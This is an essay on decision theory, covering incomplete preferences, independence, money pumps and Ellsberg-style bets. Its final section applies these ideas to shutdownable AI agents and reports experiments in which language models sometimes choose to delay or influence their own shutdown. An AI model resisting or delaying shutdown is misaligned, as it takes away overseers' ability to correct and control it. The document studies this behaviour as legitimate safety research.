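An agent who settles every gap by the same model avoids sure losses and satisfies independence, but only because she chooses like an expected utility maximiser. If she uses the model on which R has a probability of 0.60, she takes X over S and would pay up to 0.20 to do so, although S has the higher expected utility on some of her other models. She also cannot make both of the usual choices in Ellsberg's case.

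In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) describe the models as experts, such as climate scientists advising a government. They accept that following one expert would solve the problems of incompleteness and inconsistency over time, but see no objective way to choose the best expert. This is a good reason not to treat one model as correct, but a weaker reason not to use one to settle gaps, since an agent could choose it by lot and admit that the choice was arbitrary.

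She could instead make a new arbitrary choice each time. This doesn't force a loss, because she never has to follow a rule that favours one side of a gap, but it still permits losses. In the first money pump, she can exchange a sure 0.50 for a choice between X and 0.45. If she tosses a fair coin at every gap, she makes the exchange half the time and then takes the 0.45 in half of those cases, so she loses one time in four. She can prevent this by remembering what she gave up, as under Petersen's rule, and tossing the coin only between options that her earlier choices leave open.

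Bradley argues that we shouldn't take an agent's arbitrary picking among maximal options to mean that she regards them all as equally good. He treats maximality as a test that an option must pass, without claiming that every option that passes is a reasonable choice. Similarly, a vegetarian can cross every meat dish off a menu and still like some of the remaining dishes more than others. Bradley would like a stricter rule, but he finds a flaw in each one he examines.

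### Making the set of models rectangular

An agent who wants to keep the cautious rule and apply it afresh at each node can change her set of models instead. Bastianello and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Ellsberg's urn in which 30 of the 90 balls are red. The agent chooses f₄, the bet on black or yellow, over f₃, the bet on red or yellow, because f₄ has the better worst case.

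Now suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before the bet is settled. If it is yellow, both bets pay, so she is indifferent between them. If it isn't, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, so the worst-case chance of paying is 1/3 for f₃ and 0 for f₄. She would then rather have f₃ than f₄, the bet she chose.

The repair is the one that saved the maxmin agent from paying the fee on her ticket. She adds models until the set is rectangular, so that it contains every combination of what its models imply about the separate stages. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the things she might learn, she takes their probabilities from one model, p₀, and her probabilities after learning each Eᵢ from a possibly different model, pᵢ. For any event A, the new model gives

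q(A) = p₀(E₁) × p₁(A given E₁) + … + p₀(Eₙ) × pₙ(A given Eₙ).

In the urn, the original models connect the two stages, because the more yellow balls there are, the larger the share of red among the rest. The enlarged set breaks this connection. It includes a model on which yellow has a probability of 2/3 and red has a probability of only 1/3 if the ball is not yellow. It also includes one on which the ball is certainly red. (Strictly, the theorem requires at least one yellow ball, which would change the numbers only slightly.)

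On the enlarged set, the worst case for f₄ is 0, and for f₃ it is still 1/3, so she now chooses f₃ at the start and still wants it if the ball isn't yellow. Bastianello and colleagues prove that, in general, maxmin preferences based on their enlarged set are dynamically consistent. It is the largest set that keeps both the original range of probabilities for each thing she might learn and the original set of probabilities after she learns it.

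But the repair can make her choose a bet that is worse on every one of her original models. Bet f₁ pays only on red. She knows that a third of the balls are red, so on every original model f₁ has a 1/3 chance of winning and f₄ has a 2/3 chance. On the enlarged set, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The worst case is therefore 1/9 for f₁ and 0 for f₄, so she chooses f₁. She would even pay just under 0.11 to exchange a known 2/3 chance of the prize for a known 1/3 chance. This choice is dominated in Bewley's sense, though it isn't a sure loss, since the ball might be red.

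Her choice also depends on what she expects to learn. If she were going to learn whether the ball was red, instead of whether it was yellow, the original set would already be rectangular and she would choose f₄. Bastianello and colleagues accept the reversal as the effect of greater uncertainty. They also quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only when uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't affect the comparison. But it is hard to see why a source of information should make her less certain of the number of red balls when she has already counted them.

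An agent who has gaps but doesn't settle them by worst cases doesn't need this repair. Her maximal plans already remain acceptable if she updates each model by conditioning. Enlarging the set would only remove some of her preferences, such as her preference for f₄ over f₁.

### Marbles, matchsticks and Negative Dominance

So far, independence has failed only because of how the agent settles her gaps. But her gaps may also give her a reason to doubt independence before she has settled any of them, as Lederman (2023) suggests in *Of marbles and matchsticks*.

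Lederman's example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She always wants more of each, values each additional marble or matchstick as much as the last, and is risk-neutral. But she has a gap between keeping what she has and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of these trades she makes.

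It seems Mira shouldn't prefer the game to keeping what she has, since she doesn't prefer either of the game's results to what she has. Lederman turns this thought into an axiom, Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. For complete preferences, this follows from a principle hardly anyone denies, that one lottery is at least as good as another if each of its prizes is at least as good as every prize of the other.

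Yet independence requires her to prefer the game. The proof starts with a lottery that has four equally likely results:

| Chance | First lottery | Improved lottery | Average of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 1/4 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles | (same pair) |
| 1/4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |
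| 1/4 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks | (same pair) |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good to Mira as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles. The first lottery is a fair mixture of the two, so by independence it is also as good as no change.
2. The improved lottery adds four marbles to one result and four matchsticks to another. Mira therefore prefers it to no change.
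3. The first two results of the improved lottery differ only in matchsticks, so she is indifferent between an even chance of them and their average. The last two differ only in marbles, so the same is true of them. By independence, we can replace each pair with its average, which turns the improved lottery into the Hard Game.

Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, contrary to Negative Dominance. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) shows that the conflict doesn't depend on the details of her tastes. She may be averse to risk, or value additional marbles less and less, as long as her preferences over gambles involving only one good are orderly. She may also accept some trades between the two goods. The proof needs a rich enough set of outcomes, with gaps in both directions, meaning that there are two trades and she can't compare either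 with what she has.

The unanimity agent's bets have a similar structure. She has a gap between X and a sure 0.49 and another between Y and 0.49, but she prefers a coin toss for X or Y to 0.49. She doesn't violate Negative Dominance, because the axiom concerns final outcomes and she might end up with 1 if she takes the toss. Her preference is also easy to explain, since the toss gives her a 50% chance of 1 whether or not R happens. Lederman's result applies when the gaps are between the outcomes themselves, as when someone has no fixed rate of exchange between two things she values.

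### Whether an incomplete agent should drop independence too

One response is to keep independence and reject Negative Dominance. Suppose we represent Mira's preferences by a set of utility functions, one for each rate at which she might exchange marbles for matchsticks. On each function, at least one of the two trades is a gain, and the Hard Game is worth more than no change. She can therefore prefer the game without being able to say which result would be better than no change.

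Lederman accepts something like this explanation for people who think that one trade is better for Mira but that it is indeterminate which. He doubts that it helps those who think neither trade is better. Levi's rule would make the preference less surprising, because it would forbid her to keep what she has if both trades were available. But Lederman finds it implausible that she may turn down either trade when it is the only one offered, yet may not turn down both when they are offered together.

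An agent who rejects Negative Dominance can still avoid a sure loss. She may give up a matchstick to play the Hard Game and then, if someone offers to reverse whichever trade she made, accept and end up one matchstick short. But her preferences also allow her to keep the result of the game, so she can avoid the loss by planning to keep it.

The other response is to keep Negative Dominance and drop independence as well as completeness. Lederman proves that this is consistent with two further principles. The first is that Mira treats a lottery as equal to its average if she can compare all its possible prizes with one another. The second is that she prefers a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates, which means roughly that we can turn the other lottery into it by improving some of the prizes. Lederman finds the resulting failures of independence hard to explain, because the usual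 reasons for the Allais choices appeal to risk, and Mira is neutral about risk.

Mira would be safer than the maxmin agent in sequences of choices. In the theory Lederman uses for his proof, she prefers one lottery to another only if it has a higher average of one good and no lower average of the other. So mixing lotteries can create a gap in her preferences but never reverse a preference, and Gustafsson's money pump against reversals doesn't work on her. She could also count each marble as worth one matchstick and always choose the highest average total. This policy would never go against her preferences and would keep her from any sure loss in a finite tree.

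But she would lose the guarantee that a maximal plan stays acceptable. Suppose tails gives her four matchsticks for two marbles. On heads, she can choose between two options:

- give up two matchsticks for four marbles;
- gain five marbles and toss another coin to decide whether she loses four matchsticks or none.

After heads, she prefers the second option, because on average she loses two matchsticks and gains five marbles by taking it. But at the start she has a gap between the two plans, because without independence, her preference after heads doesn't imply a preference between the plans before the first coin toss. She may therefore adopt the plan to take the first option, which is just the Hard Game, and then prefer to abandon it after heads. An incomplete agent who keeps independence never has to choose between her plan and her preferences in this way.

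## Two further tests: free information and whether a theory recommends itself

In most of the examples so far, an agent loses by trading. She can also do badly by refusing to learn something useful, even if nobody is trying to exploit her. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information, but a maxmin agent sometimes does.

### The value of free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser can expect to do at least as well if she learns something for free before she chooses. Suppose she will learn which of E₁, …, Eₙ is true. Then

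Σ P(Eᵢ) × maxₐ EU(a given Eᵢ) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(Eᵢ) × EU(a given Eᵢ).

The right side is what she can expect if she picks one option without knowing the answer. The left side is what she can expect if she picks the best option for each answer. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore the answer and take the option she would have picked without it.

The proof assumes that she has the same options whether or not she learns the answer, that she updates by conditioning, and that learning it has no other effects. It also assumes that she will later choose what she now considers best given each answer. Expected utility maximisers always do this, but maxmin agents may not.

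Seidenfeld gives an example in which this last assumption fails. In terms of the earlier bets, the agent can buy a ticket for 0.40 that gives her X on heads and Y on tails. Or she can pay 0.35, see how the coin lands, and then choose either the bet for that outcome or S, the sure 0.40.

| What she does | Expected utility on every model |
|---|---|
| Buys the ticket for 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pays 0.35, sees the coin, keeps the bet | 0.15 |
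| Pays 0.35, sees the coin, takes S | 0.05 |

The maxmin agent would most like to see the coin and keep the bet. But she knows she will value either bet at 0.25 once she has seen it, and will then take S. Seeing the coin first is therefore worth only 0.05 to her, so she buys the ticket for 0.40. She pays 0.05 more than she had to for the same ticket to avoid seeing the coin first.

The information is also useful. Someone who gives R a probability of 0.30 would take S on heads and keep Y on tails, which is worth 0.20 after the price of 0.35. Without seeing the coin, she could get at most 0.15 at that price.

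The maxmin agent avoids the information because it makes her less certain of winning. Before the toss, the ticket has a 0.50 chance of paying on every model. After either heads or tails, that chance ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 across the models. Statisticians call this dilation, and a single probability function can't produce it. Seidenfeld blames the maxmin rule rather than the set of models, because E-admissibility uses the same set and gives a different result.

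On a model that gives R probability p, the best plan that includes seeing the coin is worth

½ × max(p, 0.40) + ½ × max(1 − p, 0.40) − 0.35,

which is never less than 0.15. Buying the ticket for 0.40 is worth 0.10 on every model, so no model ranks it first, and E-admissibility forbids it. If the agent compares complete plans, she has to take the information.

### When an agent with gaps may avoid information

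After heads, however, X and S are both E-admissible and maximal. If the agent takes S whichever way the coin lands, she ends up with 0.05, less than the 0.10 she could have had without looking. So whether she should look depends on what she expects to do afterwards.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele studied this problem for maximality, the rule that permits every undominated option. They found that the rule may allow an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires her to.

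Their result needs a version of sophisticated choice that allows for gaps in preferences. A sophisticated agent ordinarily predicts her later choice from her later preferences, but here those preferences leave several choices open. She therefore rules out only the later choices she would be forbidden to make and treats the rest as possible. She must reject an option now only if an alternative is better on every model, whichever of these possible choices she later makes.

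In the example, seeing the coin first is worth 0.15 if she then keeps her bet and 0.05 if she takes S. Buying the ticket for 0.40 is worth 0.10, so neither option is better in every case, and she may do either.

She never has to avoid the information, because once she has it, she could ignore it and act as she would have without it. If some step of that plan would be forbidden later, another plan is better on every model and contains only permitted steps. So she always has a permitted way to continue that is worth more than paying to stay ignorant. Even Gustafsson's precaution doesn't force her to pay, because looking at the coin could benefit her as well as harm her.

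This would change if she were certain what she would later choose. If she knew she would keep her bet, she would have to look, and if she knew she would take S, she would have to buy the ticket for 0.40. An agent who fills gaps in her preferences by comparing worst cases is certain to take S, so she avoids the information just as the maxmin agent does. Risk-weighted agents can also avoid information, as Briggs's Rhoda did when she turned down a bonus for learning which event had occurred.

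### Asking a theory how to pick

Someone who gives up independence might reply that such cases are rare, and that her theory makes up for them elsewhere. Pettigrew shows how this could happen with bets on Paolini's tennis match, each of which costs £1 and pays £3 if it wins. Suppose Paolini has an even chance of winning and the agent is very cautious, with r(p) = p³. One bookmaker offers the agent a bet that Paolini will win. A second is then equally likely to offer her another bet that Paolini will win or a bet that Paolini will lose.

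If the agent judges each bet on its own, she refuses them all, and so gives up a sure £1 when the second bet is on Paolini losing. She still prefers to refuse everything if she compares policies for the whole situation. Refusing everything is worth 0 to her, while accepting every bet is worth about −0.69. The best alternative is worth −0.14, and it is to accept the first bet and then the second only if it is on Paolini losing. By her own standards, she is therefore right to refuse everything, although this sometimes means giving up a sure £1.

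To assess a theory fairly, then, we might ask how an agent who accepts it would weigh its good results against its bad ones. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) turns this into a test. The agent doesn't know which decision she will face, but she assigns a probability to each possibility. She compares picking strategies, each of which selects one option from every decision she might face, as she might if she were leaving instructions for a stockbroker. A strategy is worth as much as the option it selects from the decision she turns out to face. The theory undermines itself if, by its own standards, she should reject every strategy that follows it.

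Expected utility theory always passes. If the agent maximises expected utility in each decision, her strategy also maximises it across all of them, and any strategy with some chance of doing otherwise is worse.

The risk-weighted agent from the fee-paying tree fails this test. Suppose she has a 0.11 chance of facing the choice at node 2, between $1 million and the gamble, and otherwise receives $1 million. She tells her broker to take the $1 million if the choice arises, because she ranks that plan above the plan to gamble, as she did at node 1. But if she faced the choice herself, she would gamble.

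An agent with the Allais preferences who would take the $1 million at node 2 fails a different version of the test, in which she receives nothing if the choice does not arise. In that version, she wants her broker to gamble. If she is indifferent at node 2, adding £1 to the gamble recreates the first problem. Any violation of independence leads to a case like these, because we can treat a mixture with a third option as uncertainty about whether the choice will arise.

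Because these probabilities might seem contrived, Pettigrew and colleagues consider an agent who expects a choice between two options whose payoffs she doesn't yet know. They try a range of probabilities for the two possible states of the world, power functions from r(p) = p^0.5 to r(p) = p², and 25 distributions of payoffs. In each case, she would do better by her own standards to use a slightly different power function. They have no general theorem for risk-weighted utility, so the theory may still recommend itself under other reasonable beliefs about future decisions.

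### Maxmin and Ellsberg's bets

The maxmin agent fails this test with the bets on Ellsberg's urn. In this version, the prizes are £10, and the bets that people usually refuse come with an extra £1. The agent has an equal chance of facing each choice. We can treat pounds as units of utility.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: f₁ | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| First choice: f₂ plus £1 | £1 | £11 | £1 |
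| Second choice: f₃ plus £1 | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Second choice: f₄ | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| Average of f₁ and f₄ | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Average of f₂ and f₃, each plus £1 | £6 | £6 | £6 |

In each choice, she takes the option with the better worst case, which is f₁ in one and f₄ in the other. But when she compares strategies in advance, taking f₁ and f₄ is worth £5 whichever ball is drawn, and taking the opposite pair is worth £6. She should therefore reject the only strategy that follows her rule.

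As Schervish and colleagues note, maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility all forbid an option if another has higher expected utility on every model. The agent with gaps must therefore reject the strategy too. But she may take either bet in each of the two choices, so she has other strategies that follow her rule, such as taking f₁ and f₃, which is best on a model that makes black unlikely.

Ellsberg's original bets don't include the extra £1. Without it, the two bets in each pair rank equally under a model with 30 black balls, so an agent with gaps in her preferences is allowed to plan to take f₁ and f₄. She isn't allowed to plan to pay extra for them in both choices, although people who strictly prefer those bets would pay something. Incomplete preferences therefore allow the usual choices in Ellsberg's case, but not the strength of preference that people report.

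### Why random picking can be impermissible

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), an earlier draft of the 2025 paper, claimed that nearly all theories for agents with imprecise probabilities undermine themselves. The 2025 paper claims more carefully that maxmin can undermine itself outright, but that E-admissibility and maximality never straightforwardly do. An agent who follows either of those two rules can use the same model for every choice, and that strategy is acceptable by the rule's own standards.

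Many other strategies are not. If the decision the agent faces is unrelated to the state of the world, E-admissibility permits a strategy only when, on at least one model in her set, the strategy is certain to select an option with the highest expected utility. So she may not use one model for some decisions and a conflicting model for others.

Maximality is sometimes more lenient than E-admissibility. If the agent gives the first Ellsberg choice a probability of only 0.1, maximality permits every strategy, including choosing f₁ and f₄ even though the other options come with an extra £1. But it becomes as strict as E-admissibility if she has precise probabilities for the decisions she might face and, on every probability model, is certain that one option will be uniquely best. Maximality then forbids planning to take sure options like S in choices like the one among X, Y and S, because S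 isn't best on any model.

Picking at random can also lower the agent's expected value. Suppose someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 if R happens, and every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She should buy if the price is below 0.25 and refuse if it is above 0.75. Between those prices she has a gap. If she tosses a fair coin in the gap, her strategy is worth about 0.5p − 0.156 on a model that gives R probability p. If she instead buys whenever the price is below 0.50, her strategy is worth 0.5p − 0.125, which is higher for every p.

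The fixed limit is better by about 0.03 on every model, so the coin is impermissible even under maximality. She buys half the time either way, but with the limit she buys only at the lower prices. She could also set her limit at 0.30 or 0.70, because each is best on the model that gives R that probability.

The same calculation applies if, instead of tossing a coin, she has no idea how she will pick and gives each choice a probability of 0.50. If she doesn't have precise probabilities for her own picks, the verdict depends on the rule. Pettigrew and colleagues suggest a way to extend E-admissibility to this case, and the extended rule still forbids her to leave her strategy open. Maximality may allow it, because on every model she should settle on one strategy, but which one differs between models. However, they find it hard to see how anyone could carry out such an open strategy, and she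 would lose this defence if she learned enough about her habits to form precise probabilities.

Random picking can also be a problem for agents with complete preferences. Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, shows that risk-averse agents who follow Buchak's theory are often not permitted to break a tie by tossing a coin. With r(p) = p², for example, an even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 1, the same as a sure 1, but a coin toss between the two is worth only 0.75. Such an agent can avoid the problem by taking either option, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences needs a policy that covers other decisions as well.

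### Whether the two tests are fair

The agents differ on both tests in the way Seidenfeld's defence of incomplete preferences would lead us to expect. The maxmin agent has to avoid useful information, and by her own standards she has to reject the only strategy that follows her rule. The agent with incomplete preferences may do badly on either test, but she can always do well without going against any of her preferences.

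Pettigrew claims that the self-undermining objection doesn't depend on whether a permitted loss counts against a theory. But his distinction between strong and weak self-undermining raises a similar question. If a theory strongly undermines itself, someone who accepts it wouldn't want any of its followers to choose for her. If it weakly undermines itself, she would reject only some of them. Weak self-undermining is much less damaging, since she can choose a representative who picks by a single model.

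The tests also overlap with the earlier arguments. The maxmin agent avoids information because she prefers a coin toss between X and Y to S, but prefers S to either bet alone. The same violation of independence made her pay the exploiter. Any violation of independence will also make a theory undermine itself for some beliefs about future decisions, so someone who already rejects independence may see the self-recommendation test as another form of the axiom.

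Pettigrew and colleagues give two reasons for still requiring a theory to recommend itself. One is that a correct theory of rational choice could not make it irrational to choose as that theory requires. But the risk-weighted agent is making two different choices. Her theory forbids her to tell the broker to gamble but allows her to gamble when she faces the choice herself, and a theory could be right about both.

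Their other reason, that the agent gets conflicting advice, is stronger. She would bind herself in advance to take the $1 million, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Unlike Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to corrupt his judgement, she expects no change in her utilities and learns nothing new about the gamble. She could avoid the conflict by changing her probabilities when she learns which decision she faces, even though that tells her nothing about the gamble. Pettigrew and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback, and it would leave her with beliefs her evidence doesn't support.

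The demand that a theory recommend itself also needs limits, because even a correct theory may advise an agent to adopt a different one if a predictor rewards people for following it. Pettigrew and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's choice of strategy doesn't affect which decisions she faces or what her options are worth. Passing the test is weak evidence that a theory is right, since a theory that permits everything also passes.

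The harder question for the agent with gaps is why she should coordinate her choices across decisions when she will face only one of them. Suppose she has set her limit at 0.50 and then hears a price of 0.60. She has a gap between buying and refusing, and she has turned nothing down, so only her policy, not Petersen's rule about past options, requires her to refuse. If she ignores the policy this once, her choice is as reasonable as any other she could make at that price. But if she expects to toss a coin whenever the price falls in her gap, she does worse under every model in her set than someone who keeps to the limit.

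## What the comparison implies for AI agents

Many AI safety researchers have expected capable AI agents to become expected utility maximisers. They reason that any other agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which a capable agent will avoid. An expected utility maximiser has to satisfy completeness and independence. People who accept this argument often also predict that capable agents will seek power and resist shutdown.

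### The missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step of this argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Researchers often cite "coherence theorems" for that step, but Thornley argues that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with expected utility and does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it implies that an undominated policy for acting on observations must maximise expected utility for some probability function. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

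A commenter objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, and proved a small theorem in response. If an agent can put a price on any switch between two outcomes, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. The commenter noted that the proof assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley replied that ruling out cycles is much less than establishing expected utility theory. The two ended up agreeing about what the theorems show, but not about whether other researchers had made a serious mistake.

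Thornley also describes a policy that protects an agent with gaps in its preferences. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Like Petersen's rule, the policy only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its options.

He then suggests that the case for the other axioms may fail too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness. This goes too far for independence, because Gustafsson's money pump against outright reversals of preference doesn't need completeness and still works on a maxmin agent that chooses by backward induction. The argument from dominated strategies therefore remains a problem for agents that drop only independence, even if it can be answered for agents with incomplete preferences.

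### Whether the gaps would close

John Wentworth had suggested viewing an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximisers, each able to veto a trade. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell develop Nate Soares's objection that the members would make contracts with one another that complete the committee's preferences. More generally, the objection is that agents with incomplete preferences would tend to bind or modify themselves until their preferences were complete.

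Suppose an agent holds a sure 0.45. It can swap this for X, the bet on R, and then swap X for a sure 0.50. One member of its committee gives R a probability of 0.25 and the other gives it 0.75. The first member vetoes the swap for X. If the agent already held X, the second member would veto the swap for 0.50. So the agent keeps its 0.45, although both members would rather have 0.50. They can solve this with a contract in which the first member allows the first swap and the second member allows the second.

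But they need the contract only because the committee judges each trade separately. An agent that compares whole plans can see that, on every model, making both swaps is better than keeping 0.45. It therefore won't keep the 0.45, but it may still end with either X or 0.50, and the gap between those two remains.

The objection is stronger when an agent expects many choices of the same kind. In the earlier example of a bet offered at a random price, an agent that tosses a coin whenever the price falls in its gap does worse on every model than one that sets a fixed limit. Setting a limit would make the agent behave more like an expected utility maximiser. But the best limit differs between models, so their agreement that the agent should have one doesn't single out one complete ranking.

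Training may close gaps in an agent's preferences more directly. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Developers often train agents in environments where the agent can always tell which state it is in. Such environments always have a best policy that involves no randomness, and an agent that learns this policy will have complete preferences by this definition.

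### Preferences in language models

Some evidence suggests that preference gaps become rarer as language models grow. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive, and more consistent across different presentations of the same comparison. The researchers interpret this as a form of emerging completeness. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

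Decisiveness is an imperfect measure of completeness, though. A model that splits its choices between two outcomes may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. Unless researchers also test slightly worse versions of the outcomes, a fall in indecision could mean fewer preferential gaps or fewer cases of indifference.

These three measures also don't test whether a model satisfies independence. A maxmin or risk-weighted agent could be just as decisive, avoid cycles, and have a utility function that fits all its choices between certain outcomes. To test independence, we would also need to observe the model's choices between lotteries and between mixtures of those lotteries.

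### Gaps and shutdown

If training tends to close gaps, a developer who wants them has to train for them. Thornley wants them because they might prevent an agent from resisting shutdown. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from its start until someone shuts it down. Such an agent might prefer making more paperclips to fewer if it would run for the same time in both cases. But it would have no preference between ten paperclips and a million if they came with different shutdown times.

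He intends this as a backup. Developers would first try to make an agent do what people want, and train it to be averse to resisting shutdown. If both attempts failed, the agent might have bad goals but would still have no reason to delay its shutdown.

The proposal needs incomplete preferences because an agent with complete and transitive preferences is neutral between a short life and a long one only when the two are exactly tied. From such a tie, making the long life even slightly better gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and making the short life better gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

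That reasoning doesn't use independence, because neither life is a lottery. But Thornley's earlier shutdown theorem needs assumptions about lotteries to show that the agent will interfere with its shutdown button. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), these include the principle that a higher chance of a preferred result is better, and a weakened form of independence, on which the agent is indifferent to shifts in probability between lotteries it likes equally.

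Dropping independence wouldn't help, as the risk-weighted agent shows. Suppose it values a short life at 1 and a long life at 2, and can raise its chance of a long life from 0.40 to 0.70 by interfering. With r(p) = p², the value of its prospects would rise from 1.16 to 1.49, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.33 to interfere. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would accept a loss of only up to 0.30.

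Unanimity preferences over models of the world wouldn't help by themselves either. If every model implies that a longer life will produce more paperclips, the agent prefers a longer life. The gaps in its preferences also close when one option becomes good enough, as when a sure 0.80 beats X. Thornley's proposal needs gaps that persist however much better one of the lives becomes, so a designer can't rely on the agent's uncertainty to produce them.

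### From gaps to neutrality

An agent with a preferential gap between short and long lives can still choose the long one. If it picks at random and can delay its shutdown without giving anything up, it may do so half the time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which blocking shutdown must always be a dominated option when the agent is instructed to shut down.

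Thornley's answer relies on the fact that, in realistic cases, resisting shutdown usually means giving something up and an agent is rarely certain how long it will run. He proves that, under some further conditions, his agents are neutral, meaning that if two options leave the same shutdown times possible, and one is at least as good given each shutdown time and better given at least one, the agent chooses it. This is close to a unanimity rule with shutdown times in place of models.

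In one case from a test of the idea on language models, a model writes a speech for a mayor and receives a score out of 10.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time on delaying it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score delays shutdown, but a neutral agent doesn't, because it would lose a point by delaying whether shutdown comes early or late.

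Thornley also argues for a stronger form of neutrality, in which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each shutdown time is. It acts roughly like a person who is certain that she cannot affect her chance of dying. He therefore describes the agent's preferences as complete once it is in use, although its training relies on gaps in them.

However, neutrality can conflict with planning ahead. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two tasks. In the first, a short run scores 7 and a long run scores 10. In the second, a short run scores 9 and a long run scores 5. If it picks the length at random in both tasks, its short runs average 8 and its long runs 7.5. If it always runs long in the first task and short in the second, its short runs score 9 and its long runs 10. A neutral agent that chose one policy for both tasks would therefore choose the second policy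 and always ask for more time in the first task.

An agent that chooses afresh in each task avoids this problem. But Thornley also relies on the agent's ability to make plans and keep to them, because this stops its preferential gaps from exposing it to money pumps. A designer would therefore have to limit what those plans can cover.

### Training experiments

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tried the method on simple agents in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves from square to square. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural-network agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

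In the gridworlds, the agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays 32 rounds in environments that look the same to it. The more often it has already chosen a round of a given length, the less reward it gets for coins collected in another round of that length. Since it can't observe its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

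The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices between lengths, on a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. For the language models, they used points on a written task instead of coins. PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
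|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, before training | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, after training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Llama, after training | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results come from gridworlds and tasks that the agents had not seen in training. The researchers were surprised that the gridworld agents became more useful, and suspect that choosing at random made the agents less likely to overfit to their training environments.

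The language models were trained on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result for a short run, and a better and a worse result for a long run. Before training, Qwen put 99.5% of its probability on the long runs. The models learned to split their choices between the better short-run result and the better long-run result.

Cases like the mayor's speech are a harder test, because the models had trained only on choices without uncertainty. On 500 such prompts, Qwen gave influencing its shutdown an average probability of 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards. Llama's average was 0.42 before training and 0.23 afterwards. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

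Results on control prompts suggest that Qwen learned roughly the intended lesson. It was nearly indifferent to influencing shutdown when doing so didn't lower the score, and favoured it when doing so raised the score for both shutdown times. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when this raised both scores, so it may have partly learned to avoid that option regardless of its effects.

A probability of 0.30 is still far from never giving something up to influence shutdown. If a model faced ten such opportunities and took each one independently with that probability, it would influence its shutdown at least once in about 97% of cases. A model that always chose its most likely answer would do much better. The tests also used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and Cullen and colleagues leave more complex agents and environments to future work.

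### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that the usefulness score leaves out a serious drawback. It measures how many coins an agent collects in a run of a given length, but not the coins it could have collected by running for longer. An agent trained this way may choose the short run half the time, however many coins a longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, which they plan to test. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, guessed that any absolute constraint of this kind would be crippling, but was not confident.

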